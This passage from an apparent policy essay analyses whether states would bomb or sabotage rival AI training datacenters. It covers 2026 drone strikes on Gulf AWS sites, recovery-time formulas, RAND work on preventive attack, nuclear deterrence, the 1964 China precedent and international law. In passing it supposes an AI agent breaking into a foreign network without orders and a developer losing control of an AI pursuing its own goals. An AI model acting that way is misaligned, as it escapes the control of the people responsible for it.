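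Hendrycks and colleagues would like rivals to agree not to fortify their datacenters. They cite as a precedent the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defenses so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. They worry that even a rumor of fortification could frighten a rival. But a government that has just seen a datacenter bombed is unlikely to leave its own exposed for the sake of stability.

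### Spreading the chips out

The UAE began to reconsider its campus soon after Iran started firing at its Gulf neighbors in March 2026. By September it was likely to replace most of the single site with a network of datacenters across the country, four people told Reuters. Officials were also considering underground buildings, and mountain sites for the most sensitive data, such as the military's. Other sources mentioned interceptors, electronic jamming, blast-resistant concrete, and extra backup power and cooling. Reuters couldn't determine how the changes would affect costs or schedules, so we can't yet use the plan to test the figures in *Superintelligence Strategy*. The first phase, a 1 GW cluster called Stargate UAE, was to go ahead at its original location with some added protection.

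Dispersal mainly makes it harder for an attacker to destroy everything. Suppose each strike has an independent 80 percent chance of destroying its target. If all the chips are in one place, one strike has an 80 percent chance of destroying them all. If they are spread across ten sites, ten strikes will still destroy 80 percent of the chips on average, but the chance of destroying all ten sites is only about 11 percent (0.8¹⁰). An attacker who wants to stop a dangerous training run completely therefore needs many more weapons and may still fail.

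Training a model across several sites is possible but harder than training it at one. In ordinary training, the chips combine their results after every step, which requires very fast connections. Developers can link nearby sites with high-capacity fiber, or let each site train its own copy of the model for many steps and combine the copies occasionally. The second method sends far less data between sites but may use the chips less efficiently. If an attack destroyed one site, the others could continue from their own copies. Dispersal also makes a project harder for satellites to find, but each site needs its own staff, power supply and defenses.

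### Iran's attacks on Amazon's datacenters

Before 2026 there was little evidence of what a military attack would do to a large datacenter. On March 1 of that year, the day after the United States and Israel began their offensive against Iran, drones damaged three facilities run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* cites the Uptime Institute, an industry body, as saying this was the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider, one of the few companies that run datacenters on an enormous scale. Amazon reported that drones directly struck two sites in the UAE and that a nearby explosion damaged a third site, in Bahrain. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut off power, and the water used to fight the fires caused more damage.

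AWS divides each of its regions into at least three availability zones. Each zone consists of one or more datacenters with their own power and cooling, up to 100 kilometers from the other zones, so that a region can keep running if one zone fails. The drones knocked out two of the three zones in the UAE. *Iranian drone strikes on Amazon data centers highlight tech's exposure* reports that the third kept working but was strained by extra traffic. Several of the country's largest banks had disruptions, as did Careem, a ride-sharing and delivery company.

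The number of ruined servers may have been small. Centrum.cz's *Íránské drony vyřadily datová centra Amazonu* cites an internal AWS document, obtained by Business Insider, that listed 14 server racks as out of service and five more as affected at the worst-hit Dubai site. A large datacenter can hold thousands of racks. The document also listed significant structural damage, flooding from the firefighting and a cooling system failure. If these figures are right, the damage to the building mattered more than the computers destroyed directly. However, this account is third-hand, and it conflicts with Amazon's public statement about whether the second UAE site took a direct hit.

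Some services were down far longer than the first reports suggested. Two days after the attack, Amazon said recovery in the UAE was progressing. More drone activity disrupted the Bahrain region on March 24, and a second zone there failed in April, leaving the whole region unavailable. On September 15, AWS announced that it couldn't restore access to Bahrain or to one of the three UAE zones, according to Reuters' *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. It was still trying to recover the other two UAE zones. It promised an update on the UAE in the coming months and on Bahrain in early 2027, so the Bahrain outage will probably last at least ten months. The National's *Amazon Web Services unable to restore Bahrain data network* (2026) reports that Amazon's next steps in rebuilding the sites are unclear.

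Most of the customers' work moved elsewhere fairly quickly. Careem transferred its systems to another region overnight and announced the next day that its services were fully back, according to Centrum.cz. After the first strike, AWS began advising its Bahrain customers to move to other regions, and most had done so before the second zone failed. Some restored backups, while others copied data they could still reach. AWS says it exhausted every option for recovering the data of customers who had kept their only copy in Bahrain and didn't move it in time.

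### What the Gulf attacks suggest about a training cluster

The attacks are good evidence that drones can put a modern datacenter out of action for months. A training cluster would be similarly vulnerable because it depends on the same kinds of electrical and cooling equipment. The attacks also suggest that repetition matters a great deal. The whole Bahrain region went down only after a second zone failed, and Centrum.cz attributes part of the slow recovery to crews having to make repairs while the conflict continued.

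They are much weaker evidence about how long a determined state would take to recover. Amazon is a company that could serve its customers from its many datacenters in safer places, so it had little reason to rush new equipment into a war zone. A government that believed it was in a race for superintelligence might spend much more and accept much more danger. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz also made it harder to bring heavy equipment into the Gulf. A war over Chinese datacenters could disrupt shipping too, but China makes much of its own electrical equipment.

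How quickly customers moved is also a poor guide to how quickly AI training could resume. A bank's systems need a modest number of servers, which a large cloud company can usually find in another region. A training run on 100,000 chips needs another 100,000 chips, wired together and with enough electricity, and there may be no idle cluster of that size anywhere. But a week's interruption, which would put a bank in serious trouble, would set a developer back little more than a week, because it can restart training from a saved copy.

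Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had hit the Bahrain site because AWS hosts American military work there. AWS declined to comment on the claim. Iran wasn't trying to stop anyone from building a powerful AI system, and no reports suggest that the damaged sites were training a leading model. So the attacks don't show whether an attacker could find the right cluster, get past a great power's air defenses, or slow a national AI program.

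The strikes' effect on construction is perhaps more informative than the loss of existing capacity, because new capacity determines how long an attack sets a country back. Work on more than $100 billion of AI projects in the Gulf has generally continued so far, with delays but no broad stoppages, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). However, insurance costs rose sharply, Iranian officials have renewed their threats against companies in the region, and further attacks might still drive investors away.

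### A simple model of the delay

A short formula gives a rough idea of reconstitution, the rebuilding of lost computing capacity. Suppose a country's stock of compute grows by a factor *g* each year and an attack destroys a share *f* of it. After *t* years, the surviving stock has grown to (1 − *f*) × *gᵗ* times the country's original stock. The country is back where it started when this equals 1, which happens after:

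*t* = ln(1/(1 − *f*)) / ln(*g*) years

If the attack destroys half the compute, *f* is 0.5. Recovery takes about 9 months if *g* is 2.5, roughly what a country might manage with all the chips it wanted. It takes about 20 months if *g* is 1.5, which could represent fairly effective export controls. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows how fast a country would add compute after an attack.

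The formula assumes that losing half the chips also halves the number of new ones that arrive. This could happen if the attack scared off investors or left the country short of sites and power. But factories and smugglers may deliver as many chips as before, in which case the country would return to its old level sooner, after ln(1 + *f*)/ln(*g*) years.

| Share destroyed | *g* = 2.5, deliveries fall with the stock | *g* = 1.5, deliveries fall with the stock | *g* = 2.5, deliveries unaffected | *g* = 1.5, deliveries unaffected |
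|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3.8 months | 8.5 months | 2.9 months | 6.6 months |
| 50% | 9.1 months | 20.5 months | 5.3 months | 12.0 months |
| 90% | 30.2 months | 68.1 months | 8.4 months | 19.0 months |

The two assumptions also lead to different long-run delays. If deliveries fall with the stock, the country stays the same number of months behind schedule permanently. If deliveries are unaffected, the delay shrinks toward zero. In that case, if an attack destroys half the compute of a country whose stock is growing 2.5-fold a year, two years later the country has 5.75 times its pre-attack compute instead of 6.25 times, which puts it only about a month behind schedule.

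Destroying one cluster would reduce the national total even less. By Epoch's estimates, China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so a cluster of 100,000 was about 5 percent of its compute. At a growth rate of 2.5, the first formula gives a recovery time of about three weeks for the country as a whole. The developer that lost the cluster would probably wait much longer, because it would have to gather chips from other owners and find somewhere to connect them, which the formula does not account for.

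### Why an attack buys least when controls have failed

In every row of the table, faster growth means a shorter delay, because a country that can easily get new chips recovers quickly. Growth is fast mainly when export controls aren't holding it back, so an attack launched because controls have failed would gain the least time. If the controls worked perfectly and the country couldn't make its own chips, *g* would be close to 1 and the damage could last for decades. But that country would be falling behind anyway, so there would be much less reason to attack it.

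The delay also depends on how the controls failed, because that affects how quickly China could add chips after the attack. If Washington had been licensing sales to China, it could stop them on the day of the strike and slow that growth. Smuggling would be harder to stop, though governments along the route might try once a war began. If China was making most of its own chips, the United States couldn't reduce the supply without attacking the factories too. An attack would therefore cause the longest delay if the controls had failed because Washington licensed sales, a policy it could reverse without an attack.

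Even a short delay may be enough. A state that is six months behind and delays its rival by nine would come out three months ahead, if the rival didn't strike back. This argument is reasonable for the state that is behind but less persuasive for the United States, which is currently ahead. The United States would be behind in the case that worries Stokes, a surprise Chinese breakthrough. But a breakthrough that let China train a dangerous model with few chips would also make it easier for China to recover from losing many.

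### A fuller simulation

One published simulation of strikes on American and Chinese compute reaches a similar conclusion in more detail. It starts with the computation needed to train a superintelligence or another very advanced system, then projects each country's chip supply and how quickly better algorithms reduce that requirement. Finally, it removes some of a country's compute and calculates how much later the country meets the requirement.

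Destroying 50 to 90 percent of a country's existing compute, and nothing else, has little effect in this simulation. Chip production keeps rising and chips keep improving, so each year adds more compute than the year before. The new supply soon makes up for the loss, much as it does in the right-hand columns of the table.

Attacking the plants that make and package advanced chips delays a rival far longer than attacking its datacenters, at best nearly ten times as long, because there are few such plants and replacing them takes years. But these attacks work best early, when the rival has yet to get most of the chips it needs and its models don't yet seem dangerous enough to justify a war. By the time the danger is clear, the rival has already installed much of the compute it needs. Attacking datacenters as well can reduce this problem, because a rival that has lost its existing chips depends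 more on new ones.

Continuing attacks cause the longest delays. In the most extreme case, a long war, the attacker destroys 90 percent of the rival's compute, then 90 percent of the new compute that comes online each month, and keeps chip plants out of operation. Even so, no attack in the last year before superintelligence delays it by more than three years. A delay of several years requires dozens of successful strikes on sites spread across the rival's territory.

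The victim can shorten the delay by reallocating its surviving compute. Much of a country's compute is used to answer customers' questions or recommend videos, or is held by companies that aren't developing advanced models. After an attack, the government could take over most of the remaining compute and give it to its best laboratory. In the simulation, the leading laboratory receives nine-tenths of the surviving compute and uses all of it for AI research. This cancels most of the effect of a combined attack on datacenters and chip plants. After a weaker attack, the laboratory can end up with more compute than it would have had in peacetime.

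The simulation assumes that the victim keeps building at the planned rate and that AI systems greatly speed up AI research, so algorithms improve quickly even after the attack. Both assumptions favor recovery. Investors and insurers might refuse to fund new datacenters that might also be attacked unless the government stepped in. Destroying chips would also delay the victim longer if algorithms improved more slowly or if progress depended more on large experiments. The simulation supports the conclusion that attacks on datacenters alone are a weak tool more strongly than it supports any exact number of years.

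### What could lengthen or shorten the delay

Emergency rebuilding would probably be faster than Amazon's recovery in the Gulf. A government at war could suspend permit rules, move power from other industries and have repair crews work around the clock. It might also use buildings it would normally reject as too expensive to run. But large transformers and advanced chips would still take a long time to manufacture. A country that kept spare equipment and prepared backup sites would recover much faster than one that started planning after the attack.

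What a developer has already learned may be worth more than its hardware. Bombing a datacenter doesn't erase model weights stored in another city or make engineers forget an algorithm. A careless developer could lose data permanently, as the loss of customer data in Bahrain shows, but a state that expected an attack would make copies. An attack is therefore most useful before a training run has produced anything dangerous. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it, though the owner may still want many to deploy it widely.

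Training also takes less compute as algorithms improve, so a developer may not need to recover all the compute it lost. Suppose better methods halve the compute required for a given model each year. The first formula then uses 2*g* instead of *g*. After an attack that destroys half the compute, the delay in reaching a particular capability falls from about 9 months to 5 at the higher growth rate, and from about 20 months to under 8 at the lower one. These figures are also illustrative, and they somewhat understate the delay, because the attack would leave researchers less compute for testing new methods.

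Attacks on chip plants work in the opposite direction, by lowering *g*. If the victim's compute grew only 10 percent a year after losing half of it, recovery would take more than seven years under the first formula. But as with sabotage, the United States would have to spare TSMC and hit China's domestic plants, and this would not stop China from importing chips. It would also be a much broader attack on the Chinese economy, since many industries depend on the same companies.

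An attacker could also strike power stations, which the escalation ladder in *Superintelligence Strategy* puts on the same rung as the datacenters they supply. The chips would survive, as they would in a cyberattack that cuts the power, so the delay would last only until the operator repaired the plant, connected to another one or brought in generators.

A rival's compute in foreign datacenters may be the hardest to reach. Bombing a site in China would not affect the chips a Chinese company rents in Malaysia, and the company might be able to rent more, just as Amazon's customers moved their work out of Bahrain. An attacker could ask the Malaysian government to cut the company off. If Malaysia refused, the attacker would have to leave that compute running or bomb a country that had no part in the dispute.

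## Retaliation, and whether states would take the risk

An attack that delayed a rival by a year could still be a terrible decision if the rival hit back. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and neither would have to limit its response to datacenters. A government considering an attack has to weigh the war it might start now against the weakness it expects later if it does nothing. Political scientists have studied this tradeoff for decades, mostly where the growing threat was an army or nuclear weapons.

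### What pushes a state toward a preventive attack

Burdette and Demelash (2025) applied this research to AGI in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a paper from RAND, an American research organization that does much of its work for the Defense Department. They left the technical questions to others and asked what leaders would do if rapid progress toward AGI continued. Their framework has four variables, which Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, quotes in his newsletter, Import AI (2025).

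The pressure to attack depends partly on how leaders expect power to shift. It is greater if they think the shift will be large and will leave them at the mercy of a hostile rival, and weaker if they expect to catch up soon or share Stokes's doubt that AGI would bring dominance by itself.

The decision also depends on how well an attack would work. Leaders have to believe that force would prevent their country's decline, and the short delays described in the last section make that hard to believe. Cost matters too, and hacking is cheaper than bombing but may achieve less.

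The remaining variable is whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. Burdette and Demelash count as conflict both war and the excessive demands a rival might make once it was stronger. If leaders think they will have to fight anyway, they may prefer to do it while they still have a good chance of winning.

A rough formula, which isn't theirs, shows how the four fit together. Let B be the harm a state expects from falling behind, s the chance that an attack prevents it, and W the harm of a major war. If r is the chance of war after an attack and q the chance of war without one, attacking looks worthwhile when:

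s × B > (r − q) × W

For an attack with a given chance of success, the risk of war that leaders should accept depends on how bad they think falling behind would be and how likely they think war is without an attack. Suppose they think that falling behind would be a tenth as bad as a major war, and that an attack has an even chance of preventing them from falling behind. If they otherwise expect peace, they should attack only if the risk of war after attacking is below 5 percent. If they already think war is 20 percent likely, they should accept a risk of up to 25 percent. If they think falling behind would be as bad as the war itself, they should accept up to 50 percent even if they otherwise expect peace.

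Burdette and Demelash conclude that a preventive war over AGI is unlikely. They think a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one, and a later version of the paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion. This is nearly the reverse of MAIM, in which the state that is behind attacks the leader. A plausible reason is that a state with AGI would know what it stood to lose and might have better weapons to defend it with, while a state trying to prevent a monopoly would be acting on a forecast. If they are right, an American government that reached AGI first might be more tempted to bomb Chinese datacenters than one that feared it was falling behind.

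Burdette and Demelash's conclusion depends on what leaders believe. In a passage quoted by Import AI, they say the odds of an attack are highest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also think that change will be rapid and that the first state to get there will keep its lead. Many people at AI companies believe roughly this, and so do Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang. The disagreement between RAND and MAIM's proponents is therefore smaller than it looks, because Burdette and Demelash could accept that a president convinced by *Superintelligence Strategy* might attack and still doubt that many presidents will be convinced.

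Clark sees a dilemma for people who advise governments. It seems crazy not to tell officials about a technology this powerful, but officials who become convinced of its power may be more willing to use force.

### Whether AGI would cancel nuclear deterrence

The political scientist James Fearon disputes the belief that AGI would give its owner a decisive military advantage. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), he argues that AGI won't let a state conquer a nuclear-armed rival, because the rival would still be able to destroy some of the state's cities.

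Fearon's example is North Korea, which has a tiny economy and about 7 percent of the population of the United States. In 1930 a country like that would have been nearly helpless against a determined great power. Now its nuclear weapons protect it from invasion, even though the United States has thousands more. He compares conflicts before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which the stronger side wins, and conflicts between nuclear powers to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the dispute can therefore win even if it is weaker. On this view, enormous economic growth from AGI would make a country richer without letting it take over China or the United States.

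AGI could overturn this only by making possible a first strike that disarms the rival or a nearly perfect defense against nuclear attack. To disarm the rival, the attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at about the same time. Thousands of parts would have to work, and nobody could test the whole plan beforehand. The target could also add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or choose its moves at random, which even a very intelligent system couldn't predict. Fearon notes that if AGI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, the United States could keep its missile submarines in Lake Superior.

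A missile shield also wouldn't stop nuclear bombs delivered by other means. A state that feared its rival would build a perfect shield could smuggle small bombs into that country in advance, perhaps along drug trafficking routes. Fearon can't rule out an AI that controls people's minds, but he thinks nuclear weapons might not be among the five worst problems in that case.

He also argues that if we may assume AGI could do anything physics allows, the only rational policy would be to destroy all such work everywhere, by force if necessary. Racing to get these powers first would make little sense, since nobody could trust even their own government with them. This argument supports something like Yudkowsky's position and counts against bombing China's project and then finishing America's.

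The main limit of Fearon's argument is that he doesn't take a considered position on AI systems that act on their own goals. A government might want to stop a rival's project because it expects the rival to lose control of the AI. Mutual nuclear vulnerability wouldn't reassure that government, because threats against cities wouldn't deter an AI that didn't care whether they survived. So his argument weakens the case for attacking to prevent domination, but has little effect on the case for attacking to prevent a loss of control.

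Fearon also accepts that AGI might make a first strike somewhat more likely to succeed without making it reliable. The other side would probably respond by building more weapons and changing how it controls them, which would also be dangerous. In an intense crisis, each side might then fear that the other was about to strike.

Mutual vulnerability would also restrain an attacker. If the United States bombed a Chinese training cluster, China could raise the risk of nuclear war in response, whatever the balance of conventional forces. Both governments might then care a great deal about the outcome, the United States because it thought its survival depended on stopping the project and China because the United States had just bombed its territory. That would be the worst case in Fearon's auction, because neither side would want to stop bidding.

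### Beliefs, and three ways to avert an attack

Karl Mueller of RAND, who wrote the next chapter, is less interested than Fearon in whether AGI would really change the balance of power. He argues that leaders act on what they expect, so a mistaken belief can start a war as easily as a true one. Even if Fearon is right, his argument won't prevent an attack if Xi Jinping or an American president doesn't accept it.

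Contributors to the collection disagree about how uncertainty affects these beliefs. Sarah Kreps thinks the long, ambiguous period before AGI is the most dangerous, because states can easily misjudge how far their rivals have got. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe expect uncertainty about the size of a lead, and how long it will last, to discourage drastic action. Both effects are possible, and which one is stronger probably depends on whether a leader without good information tends to assume the worst.

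Mueller writes that the AI race could cause a war only if it gave some leader a motive to use force and deterrence then failed. Most discussions concentrate on the motive, but China may not have one. Beijing might be content to let Americans build AGI first, steal what it can, and put the technology to better use. In that case, bombing American laboratories would destroy something China hoped to copy. Mueller also describes three approaches to deterrence that either country could use.

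The first is protection. A state can intercept attacks, hide its facilities, harden them, or spread its work around so that no single loss is crippling. A rival that expects to fail has less reason to try. But the state pays most of the cost in advance, and the attacker can target whatever is left unprotected. Protection also deters badly when attacks are cheap, because a hacker with a 2 percent chance of success and almost nothing to lose may as well try. Mueller also counts as protection a strike on the rival's weapons before they can be used, but warns that this could start a major war.

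The second is the threat of punishment. The United States and China already have forces that can punish an attacker, and Mueller thinks those forces may do much to discourage a large attack on either country's AI industry. Small attacks are harder to deter this way. Nobody would expect a nuclear war over one ruined training run, so the victim needs a lesser threat that it would carry out. It also has to know whom to punish, and an attacker who expects to remain hidden may ignore the threat.

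Another weakness of punishment in kind is that it deters the leader in the AI race much more than the state behind it. Mueller cites a chess comparison from *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, a March 2025 response to MAIM by RAND's Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Michael Mazarr: a state that is losing the race might gladly trade its rook for its opponent's queen. If China sabotages a leading American project and the United States responds by sabotaging a weaker Chinese one, China may come out ahead. To deter a state that is behind, the leader would have to threaten something other than AI, which makes the conflict larger and the threat harder to believe.

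The third approach is reassurance. Leaders compare attacking with what they expect to happen if they don't, so improving that outlook can prevent an attack. Mueller cites Japan in 1941, whose leaders started a disastrous war because they were desperate about where peace was taking them. An American president might share technology with China, open some AI work to foreign observers, or even leave datacenters vulnerable on purpose. Mueller considers it ambitious, at present, to hope that Beijing would welcome American leadership in AI. Because promises can be broken, he prefers benefits that continue only as long as both sides behave.

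A state can't be as safe as possible from attack and also reassure its rival by remaining vulnerable. For example, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want datacenters far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people, but a less deadly attack is also easier to order. Mueller mentions that a state can make its threats more believable by placing likely targets near civilians, because an attack would then seem more likely to escalate.

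Mueller favors measures that help one approach without hurting another, such as getting better at identifying who carried out a cyberattack. He also advises the leading country to stop overselling the military potential of AGI while its rival is nervous. The advice is sensible, but he admits that Washington has little influence on how AGI is described compared with companies that need to attract investors.

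### Delaney's three claims

Delaney breaks MAIM into steps and asks how likely each one is, but he doesn't reject it. For simplicity, he assumes that the United States is in the lead and China is considering an attack, though he notes that the roles could be reversed. Russia might have a stronger motive than China, because it can't compete in AI any other way.

| Claim | Delaney's probability | A main reason for doubt |
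|---|---|---|
| China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence | About 70% | Chinese leaders may not take such speculative predictions seriously |
| If so, China will carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months | About 60% | China will fear escalation, or expect to catch up |
| If so, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war | About 60% | It may be able to keep training despite the attacks, or think China is bluffing |

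Delaney draws two separate conclusions from these claims. The descriptive one is that threats and attacks will stop the United States from building superintelligence alone. The normative one is that this would be good, because the safest likely path is for both countries to advance slowly together while each remains able to sabotage the other. Someone could easily accept the first conclusion and strongly object to the second.

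Multiplying the three numbers gives about 25 percent for the descriptive conclusion. Delaney doesn't calculate how often China would attack and the United States would refuse to back down, but the same numbers imply about 17 percent. China attacks effectively in 42 percent of cases (0.7 × 0.6), and the United States refuses to back down in 40 percent of those. That wouldn't always lead to war, since the United States might only move its training to protected sites. But if Delaney's guesses are about right, there are two such cases for every three in which the whole theory works.

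These are one analyst's guesses, and small changes to them matter. If each claim were 80 percent likely, the probability that all three are true would be 51 percent. If each were 50 percent likely, it would be 12.5 percent. The claims also affect each other. Delaney points out that China is less likely to attack if it expects the Americans to fight back, so an American government could lower the second probability by convincing China that the third is low.

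Delaney argues that China might attack because nobody could hold an all-powerful United States to a promise never to overthrow the Chinese government. He considers building the promise into the AI itself, so that the system would refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, but doubts that Washington would accept such a strict limit on its own power.

He argues that the Americans might back down because voters care much more about avoiding nuclear war than about supremacy, and because China might agree to slow its own AI work in return. But a president who accepted such a deal could look weak. China has also issued many "final warnings" that came to little, so Washington might not take the next one seriously.

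According to Delaney, the long-range Chinese missiles that could reach American datacenters can carry nuclear warheads, and the United States apparently couldn't tell during their flight whether they did. An attack meant to destroy some chips could therefore look like the start of a nuclear war, which gives China a strong reason to prefer hacking and sabotage. This risk also makes a kinetic attack a much larger escalation than a cyberattack, at least for China.

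According to Delaney, whether MAIM would be *desirable* depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to make superintelligence safe without extra time, and how good a future shared with China would be compared with an American-dominated one. Someone who thinks unslowed development is almost certain to end in disaster might accept some risk of war to slow it down, while someone who thinks the technical problem is probably solvable usually wouldn't. Delaney doesn't say which of them is right.

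### What games can show

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), by Philip Root of RAND, uses a mathematical model to study whether rivals would sabotage each other. In the simplest version, each player chooses once, and the equilibrium is mutual sabotage because neither side would gain by being the only one to hold back, even though each may prefer a world without sabotage.

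Root then adds dangers that accumulate and threaten everyone, such as misuse of AI, its spread to other groups, or systems that don't do what their makers intend. These dangers can create conditions for cooperation, because winning is worth less if the AI may also destroy the winner. The bleak result for a single round is a reason to examine its assumptions, but it is weak evidence that real governments will sabotage each other, because they deal with their rivals repeatedly and can see what those rivals have done in the meantime.

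RAND has also run exercises called Day After AGI, in which participants discuss a crisis in a meeting led by a simulated national security advisor. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on sessions that used a scenario called Two Moonshots. Participants who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response. Burdette and Demelash would predict this, although both works come from RAND and may share assumptions.

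An exercise like this can reveal arguments that planners hadn't considered and assumptions that people disagree about, but not how likely an attack is. The participants know that nobody will die, and they have a few hours to discuss a scenario that somebody else wrote, so they may be bolder than real officials. They may also be more cautious, since real officials could be exhausted, frightened and worried about an election. If groups given different briefings on the same scenario made different decisions, that would be better evidence of how beliefs affect decisions than any one group's decision.

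### The attack the United States rejected in 1964

Real decisions are better evidence than exercises, and one involved the same two countries. In 1963 and 1964, American officials considered attacking China's nuclear program before it could produce a bomb. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson reconstructed the debate from declassified documents in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (*International Security*, winter 2000–01).

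President Kennedy seriously considered acting against China's nuclear program. In July 1963 he told Averell Harriman, his envoy in Moscow, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the program or accept American action against it. Khrushchev wasn't interested. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had already listed options including sabotage, a blockade and air attacks. That September, Kennedy discussed with Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, whether a few hundred commandos could reach the nuclear sites by air.

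Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, made the main case against attacking China's nuclear facilities. He thought a Chinese bomb wouldn't change the balance of power enough to justify great political damage or military risks. He estimated that an attack would shut the facilities down for perhaps four or five years, and he doubted that American intelligence had found them all.

President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers met on September 15, 1964, and decided they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation. They did not rule out an attack if the two countries were already fighting, and they agreed to ask Moscow once more about acting together, but again no joint action followed. China tested its first bomb on October 16. American analysts had thought a test that year was unlikely because they doubted China had enough material for a bomb. They expected a plutonium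 bomb, but China used uranium from a plant they didn't think was ready.

The case fits Burdette and Demelash's framework well. Officials expected only a modest shift in power, doubted the attack would work for long, and saw serious downsides. They rejected it even though it offered a delay of four or five years, longer than nearly any attack on datacenters alone would probably achieve, and even though China had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. China now has hundreds, so an attack on its territory would be far more dangerous than the one they rejected.

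But a believer in superintelligence can reply that Robert Johnson was right about the bomb, and that his reasoning fails if AI does bring permanent supremacy. The decision also doesn't show that states never make such attacks. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and in 2025 Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites in Iran. None of the countries attacked had nuclear weapons. The record suggests that governments sometimes attack a dangerous program, but mostly when the victim can't do them terrible harm in return.

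### Riding it out

If attacking is this dangerous and gains so little time, the United States needs another plan in case China gets ahead. The most developed one is in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller 2026), which RAND published in April. The goal is to survive the arrival of AGI in good shape, whoever gets it first and however fast it comes. Frelinger and Mueller say Rideout isn't meant to win the race or slow it down.

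Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient, so that an attack would achieve less, and to develop ways of countering a rival's AI-enabled weapons as they appear. They draw on the Cold War, when strategic changes made the nuclear rivalry more stable even though neither side gave up its weapons. A country that could absorb an attack would have less reason to launch one in a panic. Under their proposal, if China trained a dangerous model, the United States would develop defenses against what the model could do rather than attack the training cluster.

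A blog review, *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), praises Frelinger and Mueller for rejecting MAIM's willingness to attack AI infrastructure. It also credits them with recognizing that fear of a rival's first-mover advantage can lead to sabotage or war even if the advantage is imaginary. Mueller made this argument about beliefs earlier, and it is now used to support a policy.

If AGI spreads gradually through armies and economies, rideout seems a better option than attack, because there would be time to build the countermeasures. It is weakest in the case MAIM's supporters fear most, where AI advances so fast that every defense is out of date before anyone can install it. Resilience also costs money, and the private companies that own most of the American AI industry may resist paying for protection they don't think they need. A rival could also take protective measures as a sign of hostile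 intentions, as Hendrycks and Khoja's remark about hardened projects suggests. That risk seems smaller if Washington openly protects many ordinary facilities than if it buries one secret cluster.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr, who helped write the first RAND reply to MAIM, proposes replacing threats of preventive war with mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. His plan relies more on the rival's cooperation than Rideout's does, so it would be safer if it worked but harder to start.

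Some cooperation of this kind began in September 2026. After a summit between Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue about advanced AI, which Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Beijing confirmed the dialogue the next day under a plainer name, and the two governments planned another exchange by November. A channel could help most with ambiguous cases, such as a failed training run that might be sabotage or an AI agent that breaks into a foreign network without orders, because each government could ask the other what happened before retaliating. Asking would help only if the government believed the answer, and a state that had carried out covert sabotage would have strong reason to deny it.

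## What international law says about attacking a datacenter

A state that bombed a rival's training cluster because its own export controls had failed would almost certainly break international law. The rival would not have broken a promise by getting the chips or attacked anyone by training a model on them. The law on secret sabotage is less settled. If the two states were already at war, the legality of a strike would depend mostly on how the enemy's military was using the datacenter.

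### Whether evading the controls wrongs the United States

Chip export controls are American law. They bind people and companies under US jurisdiction, and a smuggler can go to prison for breaking them. But China never agreed to the controls, so it has no duty to the United States to obey them or enforce them on Chinese companies.

In *Case Concerning Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986), the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, ruled against the United States for supporting rebels in Nicaragua and mining the country's harbors. It also stated the underlying principle that no rule limits a state's armaments unless the state has accepted that rule, by treaty or otherwise. It is hard to see why China would need American permission to build a datacenter if it doesn't need permission to build missiles.

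Under the same judgment, a state that sells chips may stop trading with another whenever it likes unless a treaty obliges it to continue. China says the World Trade Organization's rules create such an obligation, and it filed a complaint there about the chip controls in December 2022. Those rules forbid most export bans but let members protect their essential security interests.

The chip export controls are most open to challenge where they cover goods that foreigners make and sell abroad. A state may regulate conduct outside its borders only if it has a genuine connection to it. Transnational Litigation Blog's *How to Criticize U.S. Extraterritorial Jurisdiction (Part II)*, based on a 2023 lecture, finds such a connection for most of the October 2022 controls. The limits on shipments from the United States are based on territory, and the ban on American engineers helping Chinese chipmakers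 is based on nationality. According to the post, the foreign direct product rules, which cover Taiwanese chips with no American parts, are harder to justify because a technology's origin isn't an accepted ground for jurisdiction.

Voetelink (2023), in *The Extraterritorial Reach of US Export Control Law*, defends these rules under the protective principle, which lets a state legislate against foreign conduct that threatens its security. The usual examples are espionage and counterfeiting the state's currency, so he admits that applying the principle to Chinese AI development is "a big step".

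The silence of America's allies may help its legal case for the chip controls. In 1982, European governments protested when Washington tried to stop foreign companies from selling equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline, and President Reagan lifted the controls that November. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have not protested the chip controls in the same way. The blog considers this relevant because customary law develops from what states do and accept, but Voetelink warns that people could easily mistake silence for consent.

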